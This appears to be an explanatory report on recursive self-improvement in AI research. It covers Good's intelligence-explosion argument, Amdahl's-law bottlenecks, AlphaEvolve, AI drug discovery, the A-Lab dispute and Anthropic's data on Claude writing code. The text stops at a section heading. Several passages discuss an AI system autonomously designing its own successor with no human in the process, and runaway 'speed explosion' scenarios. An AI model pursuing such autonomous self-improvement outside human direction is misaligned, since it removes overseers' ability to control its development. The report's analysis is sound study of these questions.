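# AI research as a science whose results improve its own researchers

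## What it means for a science to improve its own researchers

AI research is the work of finding better ways to build and train artificial intelligence. AI systems now do part of that work, so a discovery can improve the systems that help make the next one, which doesn't happen in most sciences. People who study the question disagree about how much this can speed up AI progress. Much of the disagreement is about fairly mundane matters, such as how companies build models and how long a discovery takes to reach the AI systems that do research.

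Two Google DeepMind systems show the difference. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A biologist can search the predicted shape for a pocket where a drug molecule might bind, then make and test some candidates. This may lead to a medicine years later, but the medicine won't make AlphaFold any better at predicting the next protein's shape.

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that uses Google's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the changes that score well on an automatic test. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation in a training run. This made the routine 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The gain was small, but Gemini had helped to shorten its own training, and a later Gemini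 could in turn drive AlphaEvolve.

Whether a result improves later AI research depends on where it is used, whichever AI produced it. Google DeepMind (2026) listed uses of AlphaEvolve outside AI research, including delivery routes for the firm FM Logistic that were 10.4 per cent more efficient and saved over 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Shorter delivery routes do not improve Gemini, except through any money such work brings in to spend on chips. A *feedback loop* is a path by which the output of AI research becomes an input to later AI research, and AlphaEvolve's matrix routine is part of one.

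### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts as a collection of ideas, such as a new rule for adjusting the network during training or a different mixture of web text and computer code to train on. Researchers first try each idea on small models, which take less compute to train. They train one copy with the change and one without, then compare the two. If the advantage holds at several sizes, they may trust it at full size. Some ideas that look good in small models turn out to be useless in large ones, and discovering this late wastes a lot of compute.

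Pretraining takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and picks up general knowledge and abilities in the process. Post-training is shorter. The company trains the model on examples of the behaviour it wants, and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. Engineers also build scaffolding, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a text predictor into an agent that can run programs for hours. They can change the scaffolding without retraining the model. The company then tests the model's abilities and dangers before releasing it.

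A model can start to help with research before it is released. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, includes a chart of code output per engineer that marks staff access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's launch. Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). It reported that Claude could already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in choosing what to aim for.

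AI can contribute at any of these stages, and the stage affects how soon an improvement can be used. Agents can use a better scaffold the same day, but a better pretraining recipe can't be used until the next pretraining run.

AI companies use computing power, or compute, in three ways. *Training compute* produces the models that a company releases. *Experiment compute* is used for trial runs that test research ideas. *Inference compute* runs finished models, both for customers and for the company's own work, such as when an agent writes its training code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments used the other 90 per cent. Experiments here include all training that did not directly shape a public product.

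Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for spending on inference used in research. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. That is hard to interpret without the starting share, because the rise could have been from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. Much the same chips can serve all three uses, so compute saved on one can go to another. Google could have used the time that AlphaEvolve saved in training Gemini to train a slightly larger model or run more experiments.

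### Good's argument and its unstated step

The idea that such a loop might run away is much older than the systems. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected that after the first machine of that kind, ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

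1. Suppose that a machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can. If people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is in the same position, and so is the one after it. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

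The steps in Good's argument imply a series of better machines, but not how much better each one is. The explosion he thought would "unquestionably" follow also requires each machine's gain to be large enough to produce the next, a premise he left unstated. Chalmers named a version of this premise the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He takes the explosion seriously, but calls this thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument.

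The thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. In Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain over the infinite series is about 21 per cent, so there is no explosion even though every machine is better than its designer, as step 3 requires.

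The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the record of science gives reason to expect diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept doubling the capacity of its chips on schedule, but its research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so it needed enormous increases in labour and capital to keep up. On this view, handing the work to machines does not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in whoever is working on it. Thorstad adds that bottlenecks limit improvement. Speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work, by any amount, cannot make the whole algorithm more than ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before.

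This is a strong reply to Good's "unquestionably", but it is weaker as a prediction about AI research. The chip industry's extra effort came from outside, as more engineers and more money, whereas AI research might supply some of its own in the form of more and better AI researchers. Whether that supply grows faster than the problems get harder is an empirical question that the history of semiconductors cannot settle. Thorstad is also arguing against a very large claim, that machines will come to exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He grants that falling research productivity may not severely threaten progress a short way beyond current knowledge, so a more modest acceleration could occur even if his objection is right.

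Chalmers also restated the argument without the word "intelligence", in a form that fits present systems better. If having more of a capacity G (his example is programming ability) brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have G, then G will explode unless something intervenes. Other capacities will rise only to the extent that they correlate with G. On this account, the ability to predict protein structures improves if better AI researchers happen to produce better protein predictors, but it doesn't drive the process because it contributes little to producing better AI researchers. Chalmers notes that the process can begin with a system below human level, provided that system can build one significantly better than itself.

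### Definitions of recursive self-improvement

The usual name for AI improving AI is *recursive self-improvement*, or RSI. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, with popularising it from 2001. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects quotations that show how the meaning has changed. In 2007 Yudkowsky tied the term to a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. Most current writers mean a looser process in which one model helps a company build the next.

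They agree on little beyond that. In a research note for METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of frontier models, two of the economics paper's authors sort uses of the term by how much feedback each writer requires. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic require full autonomy, meaning an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human in the process.

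People who accept the same facts can disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun because they define it differently. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff. Someone using the loosest definition could agree and still say that RSI has begun. Usage has shifted even in discussions of Anthropic alone. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research, and called this "a process known as recursive self-improvement". A month later Anthropic used the term for full autonomy and wrote "We are not there yet". According to passages that Cunningham gathers, Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one in which AI laboratories' productivity begins to compound.

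Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines recursive self-improvement most broadly. Ord includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where an AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. This report also uses the term broadly, to mean AI contributing to the making of better AI. Cunningham and colleagues object that if a technology only has to contribute to its own improvement, almost any technology since the dawn of humanity qualifies. They avoid the term in favour of "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing power. But the narrower definitions assume in advance how much AI's contribution has to matter. Under the broad definition, AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent counts as recursive self-improvement, and how much it matters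 is still an open question.

Even the broad sense excludes some self-correction. When a model checks and corrects an answer, that answer improves, but no later AI does unless the correction goes into a scaffold, a training set or a finding that someone uses. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, complain that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions, from a system that revises its own output to one that conducts AI research.

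### Measuring capability, and the two questions

Judging whether one model's gain produced a larger or smaller gain in the next requires a scale, and the choice of scale can change the answer. Chalmers points out that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm.

The scale in commonest use in this debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Single benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, stop being informative once the best models score near 100 per cent. The ECI joins many of them together, 41 by Epoch AI's count, using models that took more than one test to work out how hard each test is relative to the others. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, each model gets a capability *C*, and the expected score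 follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Success on hard tests raises *C* more than success on easy ones.

The ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful, so a 10 per cent higher ECI does not mean that a model is 10 per cent more capable. When Cunningham and colleagues need percentages, they use the exponential of the index, which grows by a fixed factor with each added point. Chalmers's worry also applies to the index, because steady progress on the ECI corresponds to exponential progress in the length of task a model can complete. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures task length in human working time. The index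 also has the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can tune models to the tests, and a specialised system may score low while being excellent at its speciality, which could well be AI research.

Given such a scale, the importance of the feedback depends on how much each gain in capability adds to the next and how long it takes to do so. The time can matter as much as the size of the gain, as an old argument about computer speed shows. Suppose that AI designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and that they run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the whole infinite series is over in four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and notes that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since the designers need not become any more intelligent.

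If every generation of AI is 10 per cent better than the last and always takes a year to produce, each improvement is proportional to the current level, but progress only compounds at a constant 10 per cent a year. Ord shows that growth heads towards infinity at a definite date only if the time around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. This would be hard to achieve in any loop that includes months of pretraining.

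## Why laboratory work limits AI in other sciences, and whether self-improvement escapes that limit

Months of pretraining are short compared with the time it takes to test a drug. A company has to give the drug to people and observe its effects, and computers can't speed up that observation. AI has already sped up the early stages of drug discovery and parts of materials science, so both fields provide evidence about what happens when only some of the work becomes much faster.

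### Drug discovery after AlphaFold

The first part of drug development ends with a preclinical candidate, a molecule that looks good enough to test in animals and then in people. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) cites a company that reported reaching this point in 18 months with a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. It usually took at least five or six years.

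Later, drugs are tested in people in three phases, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* sets out as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes them. Phase I checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people and takes several months. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients and can take two years. Phase III compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. About 70 per cent of drugs pass the first phase, 33 per cent of those pass the second, and 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder pass the third, so only about 6 per cent of drugs that enter trials pass all three. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) estimates that the whole process takes up to 15 years and costs up to $2.6 billion. The economics site ProMarket finds that most of that money goes on trials, including failed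 ones, and that AI has so far made almost no difference to trials.

No drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, on 18 November 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, which discovered it, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial of rentosertib, its drug for pulmonary fibrosis. Based on the FDA's figures, that trial could last until 2030.

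AI could still help by sending better candidates into the trials. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, examined the pipelines of biotech companies built around AI and found that 80 to 90 per cent of their AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I. The size of that advantage depends on the baseline: *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, a commentary from March 2026, gives a historical average of 40 to 65 per cent, while the FDA's figure is 70. In Phase II, ProMarket reports a success rate of around 40 per cent, about the same as for other drugs. The analysis covered only about two dozen molecules, so the Phase II rate is based on very few.

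If the usual Phase I success rate is one half, a rise to 85 per cent means 34 of every 100 candidates reach Phase III, up from 20. That would be a substantial gain, but each trial would still take as long as it does now. The pattern makes sense because AI has learned a good deal about which molecules the body will tolerate, but often only trials in patients can show whether blocking a particular protein helps with a disease. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial.

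### What the A-Lab made in 17 days

Materials science has no patients to wait for, so automation should be able to go further, but someone still has to make each predicted crystal and confirm what it is. A materials scientist quoted in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) estimated that a chemist can produce one or two new materials in five years. By contrast, a Google system predicted 2.2 million new crystals. Another team's algorithm screened possible crystals for $2.50 in electricity per compound identified, and the team then chose six candidates to pursue and reported one new material.

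The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was an attempt to automate this second part too. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software compares the scattering pattern with the one expected from the target crystal to determine whether the synthesis worked, and adjusts the recipe if it didn't. According to Chemistry World, the laboratory's team reported in 2023 that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, in 17 days of independent operation at 21 experiments a day.

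*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the compounds and concluded that none of them was new. Leeman and colleagues' main objection was that the predictions gave each element its own set of positions in the crystal. In real crystals, two elements often share positions at random, and the disordered version is often a compound that chemists already know. When the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, X-rays may not distinguish the ordered crystal from the disordered one. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. They also objected that, with so many known materials, it isn't enough to show that an X-ray pattern fits the hoped-for compound. The chemist also has to rule out known compounds, mixtures of them, and leftover ingredients.

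In January 2026 the A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) published *Author Correction*, which explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, re-analysed the other 40 by hand, and confirmed 36, with four inconclusive. The two sides still disagree about how many compounds the software identified correctly, but the team has given up the claim of novelty that had made the result exciting.

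It took more than two years to work out what the robots had made in 17 days. The robots seem to have made synthesis much faster, but checking the products became the slow step, and Leeman and colleagues name automated X-ray analysis as one of the field's bottlenecks. In the A-Lab team's newer procedure, according to Dairaghi, the software flags ambiguous results for a human expert to review.

Checking is much easier in some fields. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program will verify every step. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that fields will accelerate at different rates depending on how well they can remove such validation bottlenecks, with formal and theoretical work going first. This suggests that it may be wrong to separate AI research from all the other sciences, since mathematical results can be very easy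 to check. However, few theorems make AI better at proving further theorems.

### Amdahl's law

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, which both cases bear out, is an instance of a rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl described in 1967 for programs that run on many processors at once. Take a project that lasts one unit of time. A fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, and the remaining 1 − *p* takes as long as before. The project now lasts (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so the overall speed-up is

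$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero but 1 − *p* stays the same, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however fast the improved part becomes.

Suppose that AI makes 60 per cent of a project run ten times faster. The project now takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its former time, so it runs about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did that 60 per cent instantly, the project would take 0.4 of its former time, so it would run at most 2.5 times faster. The tenfold speed-up therefore achieves most of the possible gain, and the work that AI did not speed up then takes 87 per cent of the project's time.

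The drug figures are similar. If finding a candidate takes one and a half years instead of five and a half, a 15-year programme shrinks to 11 years, a speed-up of about 1.4. Instant discovery would shorten it to nine and a half years, a speed-up of about 1.6. These figures are rough because they combine an upper estimate for the whole process with one company's account of its own best case, but better numbers wouldn't change them much.

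Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical 36-month biomedical project. They assume 24 months of mental work, such as reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months are fixed, because cells have to grow or a tumour has to progress. If AI makes the mental work a hundred times faster but the laboratory work takes as long as before, the project still takes 12.2 months. If robots also make the other nine laboratory months 25 times faster, it takes 3.6 months. The whole project is then ten times faster, and the fixed months' share of it has risen from a twelfth to five sixths.

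Their speed-up factors come from the high end of published results, often for single tasks in favourable conditions. The eight senior researchers they surveyed were doubtful. Seven thought the 25-fold figure for carrying out experiments was too high, and one pointed out that taking blood from 200 people "simply take[s] a definite time". The model estimates how fast each present step of research can go and, by design, excludes replacing a biological experiment with a simulation. Amdahl's ceiling applies to a fixed set of tasks, so a researcher who finds a way to skip a slow task can exceed it.

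### The case for treating AI research differently

AI research needs no patients or furnaces. The product is mostly software, and researchers can test a change to it by running a program. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that progress could be especially rapid for this reason, because better software needs no new factories. Put together with the feedback loop, this gives an argument that Amdahl's ceiling should matter less in AI research than in biology:

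1. In other sciences, AI speeds up one stage of the work and leaves the rest alone.
2. In AI research, the output is a better AI researcher, which improves the work at every stage.
3. Each delay that AI removes therefore helps it to remove the next.
4. So the lesson about bottlenecks does not carry over from other sciences to AI research.

The first premise is too simple. Hebenstreit and colleagues divide biomedical research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication, and find that AI helps to some degree with all of them. AI may even help with clinical trials. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* gives the example of software that searches health records for suitable patients, which could shorten recruitment, though not the observation period afterwards. Other sciences also have their own feedback loops. When chemists make a predicted crystal, its structure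 goes into a public database, the Materials Project, and becomes training data for the next predictor.

A biologist's results still do little to produce the next general-purpose model, but we can't infer from this whether the slow steps in AI research are any easier to shorten than those in biology.

The second premise depends on what AI research has produced. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routine made Gemini cheaper to train, but it did not give Gemini better judgement about which experiment to run. Much of the current loop consists of efficiency gains like this one. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler describes the loop as a collection of specialised tools that automate routine tasks, rather than a single entity rewriting itself.

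Amdahl's ceiling also applies within AI research when AI improves some parts of the work but not others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two start out using equal amounts of compute, a tenfold reduction in one cuts the total to 55 per cent, and eliminating it would still leave half. The result is a "growth spurt" that stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other process. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes more.

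In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Nathan Lambert argues that the important parts of AI research are the ones that are hard to automate, such as looking through data, building intuitions, and making large bets on a feeling. In work on Tülu 3, an open language model, a small set of artificial examples meant to teach the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Nobody had been optimising for that, and Lambert calls it a lucky find. An AI that raises its test score in steady steps might never come across it.

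A reader defending the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027* replied beneath Lambert's essay that this misses the point. In the scenario, AI systems eventually outperform people at all of AI research, including messy data work and whatever else turns out to matter. If such systems arrive, the second premise holds by definition. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) helps locate the disagreement by applying Amdahl's law to teams of AI agents working under a person. The part that won't speed up is the person's thinking about anything new, which is a limit only as long as a person has to do it. Lambert's doubts were about the models of 2025, and they would be much weaker for a model with good research judgement.

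Even the fast scenario has bottlenecks. On the figures in the same reply, *AI 2027* has 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, each running at 40 times human speed, which is equivalent to about 8 million workers. The forecast speed-up in research was about 25-fold. A company would need about 320,000 researchers already for 8 million to be a 25-fold increase, and no AI company has nearly that many. The forecasters must therefore have expected something other than a shortage of workers to hold the research back.

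### Steps that are not thinking

The third premise combines sound arithmetic with a claim about AI research. In the earlier example, AI makes 60 per cent of a project's work run ten times faster. If it then does the same for another 20 per cent, the project's duration falls from 0.46 to 0.28 of the original, which makes it 1.6 times faster. The second change would have made the project only 1.2 times faster if it had come first. Removing a delay gives a larger speedup once other delays are gone, but this is just as true of drug development.

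The claim particular to AI research is that a better researcher also shortens the time spent waiting. Much of that time is spent waiting for computers to finish training or testing a model, and here the case for the claim is fairly good. A better researcher can write code that does the same training in fewer operations, as Gemini did through AlphaEvolve, and can plan tests on small models that may make large runs unnecessary. Biologists can also plan better, and can sometimes choose a faster-growing organism, but they have far less control over how long a cell takes to divide than AI researchers have over training, which is the process they are trying to improve.

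More efficient training may not shorten the calendar wait between models. *Gustafson's law*, from 1988, is the standard counterpoint to Amdahl's law. It holds that people often use extra computing speed to take on a larger problem in the same time, instead of finishing the old problem sooner. A company that learns to train last year's model in half the time may train one that needs twice as much computation, and so get a better model after the same wait. Shortages of computing power or data could also slow the work, whether people or AI systems do it.

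Some delays involve neither thought nor computation. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. Making the reviewer a hundred times faster would save about six hours per round and leave nearly all of the 17 weeks. AI companies can avoid this delay by using their results without publishing them, which is a considerable advantage over medicine. They still have to wait for decisions that managers want to make themselves, and for suppliers to build chips and data centres.

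A single step of fixed length is enough to bring back the limit on the speed of progress. Suppose that each new model takes nine months of research and three months of training, and that each model lets researchers work twice as fast as the one before. The time per model falls from 12 months to 7.5, then 5.25, then 4.1, but never goes below three. If each model also shortened the next training run by a fifth, that minimum would disappear. The third premise requires this kind of repeated shortening for every step that can't run alongside the others.

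Amdahl's law leaves out an important factor, the quality of the work. It gives the time needed to finish a fixed research project, but a better researcher may choose a better project. The same three months of training would then produce a larger improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), that more time does not always make up for a less able mind. He wrote that a chimpanzee could not do in 100 years what a human does in 95. Drug discovery can also gain from better choices, since a better candidate makes a trial of the same length more likely to succeed.

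The fourth claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. AI research has fewer steps of fixed length than medicine does, and researchers can make its main physical process more efficient. These are reasons to expect a higher limit that moves as the research advances, but not to expect no limit at all. Even if AI research escaped its own limit, that would do little to speed up a drug trial. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, and would still do so even if the systems learned to improve themselves.

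### Compilers and computer chips as precedents

People used computing tools to help build the next generation of those tools long before language models existed. A compiler, for example, is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Compilers are themselves written in code, so programmers use one version to build the next. Engineers also use computers to design the chips for later computers.

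Yudkowsky explains why an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, does not keep improving when it is run on its own code. The new compiler makes the same improvements as the old one, only sooner. Running it on itself again gains nothing more, because it has no new way to improve a program. He compares this to a person who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond, and spends the $500 it pays each year. The person's income rises once, to $100,500. For the income to compound, the person has to keep reinvesting the payments. Reinvesting 80 per cent of a 5 per cent return makes the holding grow by 4 per cent a year.

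Yudkowsky also proposed testing the strength of a feedback loop by changing its output and seeing how much the rate of progress responds. For chips, he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, or were given computers from ten years in the future without the knowledge of how to build them. He guessed that chips would double in 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the future ones, instead of 18, though he said he had never worked at Intel. One commenter objected that nobody could design or simulate a modern chip on such old machines. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would connect many of them together and carry on, at a cost that was small compared with its other spending. The test is a good one, and AI companies could apply something like it by taking away their researchers' newest models.

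He then imagined that the engineers were themselves software, running on the chips they designed. Write *t* for calendar time and *y* for the working time the engineers have experienced. In the ordinary world the two pass at the same rate, and chip speed grows as *e^t*. If progress really depends on how long the engineers have worked, and they work at the speed of their own chips, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^y, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = -\ln(C - t)$$

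where *C* is a constant fixed by the starting point. As *t* approaches *C*, *y* goes to infinity. This is Chalmers's speed explosion again, in continuous form. Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and used it only to show how much stronger the feedback becomes when engineers run on the chips as well as using them.

To get this result he had to assume that the engineers' robots and sensors sped up along with their thinking, so his model already includes the third premise of the argument about AI research. If the robots improved more slowly, they would limit the rate of progress. Even on his account, running the engineers on the chips doesn't guarantee an explosion, because their speed would stay flat if they found nothing for a decade of their own time. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth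 accelerating, and that the model left out the usual elements of even a simple theory of growth.

The history of chips supports Hanson's caution. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad uses this eighteen-fold fall in research productivity to argue against Good.

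In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of "researchers" in that figure by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the wage of a highly educated worker. The result is not a headcount, because it also includes spending on laboratory equipment and materials. Other ways of deciding which spending across the industry was relevant gave increases from 8-fold to 26-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the exact increase is uncertain.

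Engineers had better computers in almost every one of those years, so the industry needed the 18-fold increase even with the help of its own products. Without this feedback, it might have needed far more researchers, or Moore's law might have ended sooner. But the feedback was not strong enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problem, which shows that a feedback loop alone does not guarantee acceleration.

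Those computers took over calculation and simulation, but engineers still decided what to build and worked out why it failed. The supply of researchers still depended on how many people the industry could train and pay. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If the engineers had been programs whose number grew in proportion to the transistor count, the industry would have had far more than the 18-fold increase in researchers it needed.

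That comparison ignores that three million times as many engineers would have had to share the same factories and test equipment, and that many would have repeated one another's work. Bloom and colleagues note that, because of such duplication, doubling the number of researchers may produce less than twice as many new ideas. Still, the size of the gap shows how much could change if AI research supplied its own researchers, which the chip industry never could.

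## AI systems as research workers

The most direct feedback loop occurs when a company's researchers use its latest model to help build the next one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped to post-train a smaller model and had saved researchers several weeks.

The time a model saves depends on the kind of work. Writing the code for a training run means making it correct and fast. Running a specified experiment means taking a question and a measure of success that someone else has chosen, getting the experiment to run, watching it and reporting the result. Choosing what to investigate means deciding which question is worth a month of computing, what evidence would settle it, and when to give up. AI companies have published many figures about writing code but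 few about choosing what to investigate.

### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90 per cent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

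Output per engineer rose as well. The number of lines an engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many as in 2024. (The article's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would make the comparison slightly different.)

Claude's real share of the code is probably well above 80 per cent. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes four fifths of it, the remaining fifth is still 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. People who delegate most of their coding are unlikely to be typing more than they used to. Anthropic also notes that its method misses some of Claude's code, and that the unattributed lines include files generated by other software.

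Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. A long program is worth no more than a short one that does the same job. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were presumably worth less to Anthropic than four years of a person's work, or it would have assigned someone to them already.

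Most of the code seems to work. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions. Engineers also chose which tasks to hand over, so the rate could change just because they delegated different work. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days.

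Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown, much as identifying the products did at the A-Lab. It now has Claude read every proposed change first. When staff ran this reviewer on old changes, they found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

### Why measures of uplift disagree

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excluded the extra clean-up work that inflates the line count. Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

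The best-known evidence of that tendency is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Afterwards the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20 per cent.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests one reason why AI saved less time than the developers thought. METR gave an AI agent 18 tasks from projects like theirs to do on its own. The agent's code often worked, but none of it was ready to merge because of missing tests, poor formatting or low general quality. A developer who sees working code appear in minutes may not notice how long it takes to get that code ready to merge.

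The trial used tools from early 2025, so its slowdown is a poor guide to the agents of 2026. In METR's May 2026 survey, the reported gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, well below the median at Anthropic, though this survey also relied on people's own estimates. Developers' tendency to overestimate their speed may last longer than the slowdown. Those in the trial thought they were working 1.25 times as fast but were working 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error, but even a bias that large would leave a large gain.

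Even without any bias, the measures would give different results. Suppose a researcher spends half of each project writing code and half planning and interpreting, and an agent makes the coding four times faster. A timed trial of coding tasks would show an uplift of 4, but by Amdahl's law the whole project would finish only 1.6 times faster. If the agent's programs were also twice as long as the researcher's, lines of code per day would rise 3.2-fold. All three numbers would be correct, but someone asked for a single estimate might well give the 4, because coding is the part of the job that feels different.

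A timed trial can also understate the benefit, since it compares the same task with and without AI and leaves out projects that only became feasible with AI. None of these metrics directly measures research progress, because a team that runs twice as many experiments may learn less than twice as much.

### Running specified experiments

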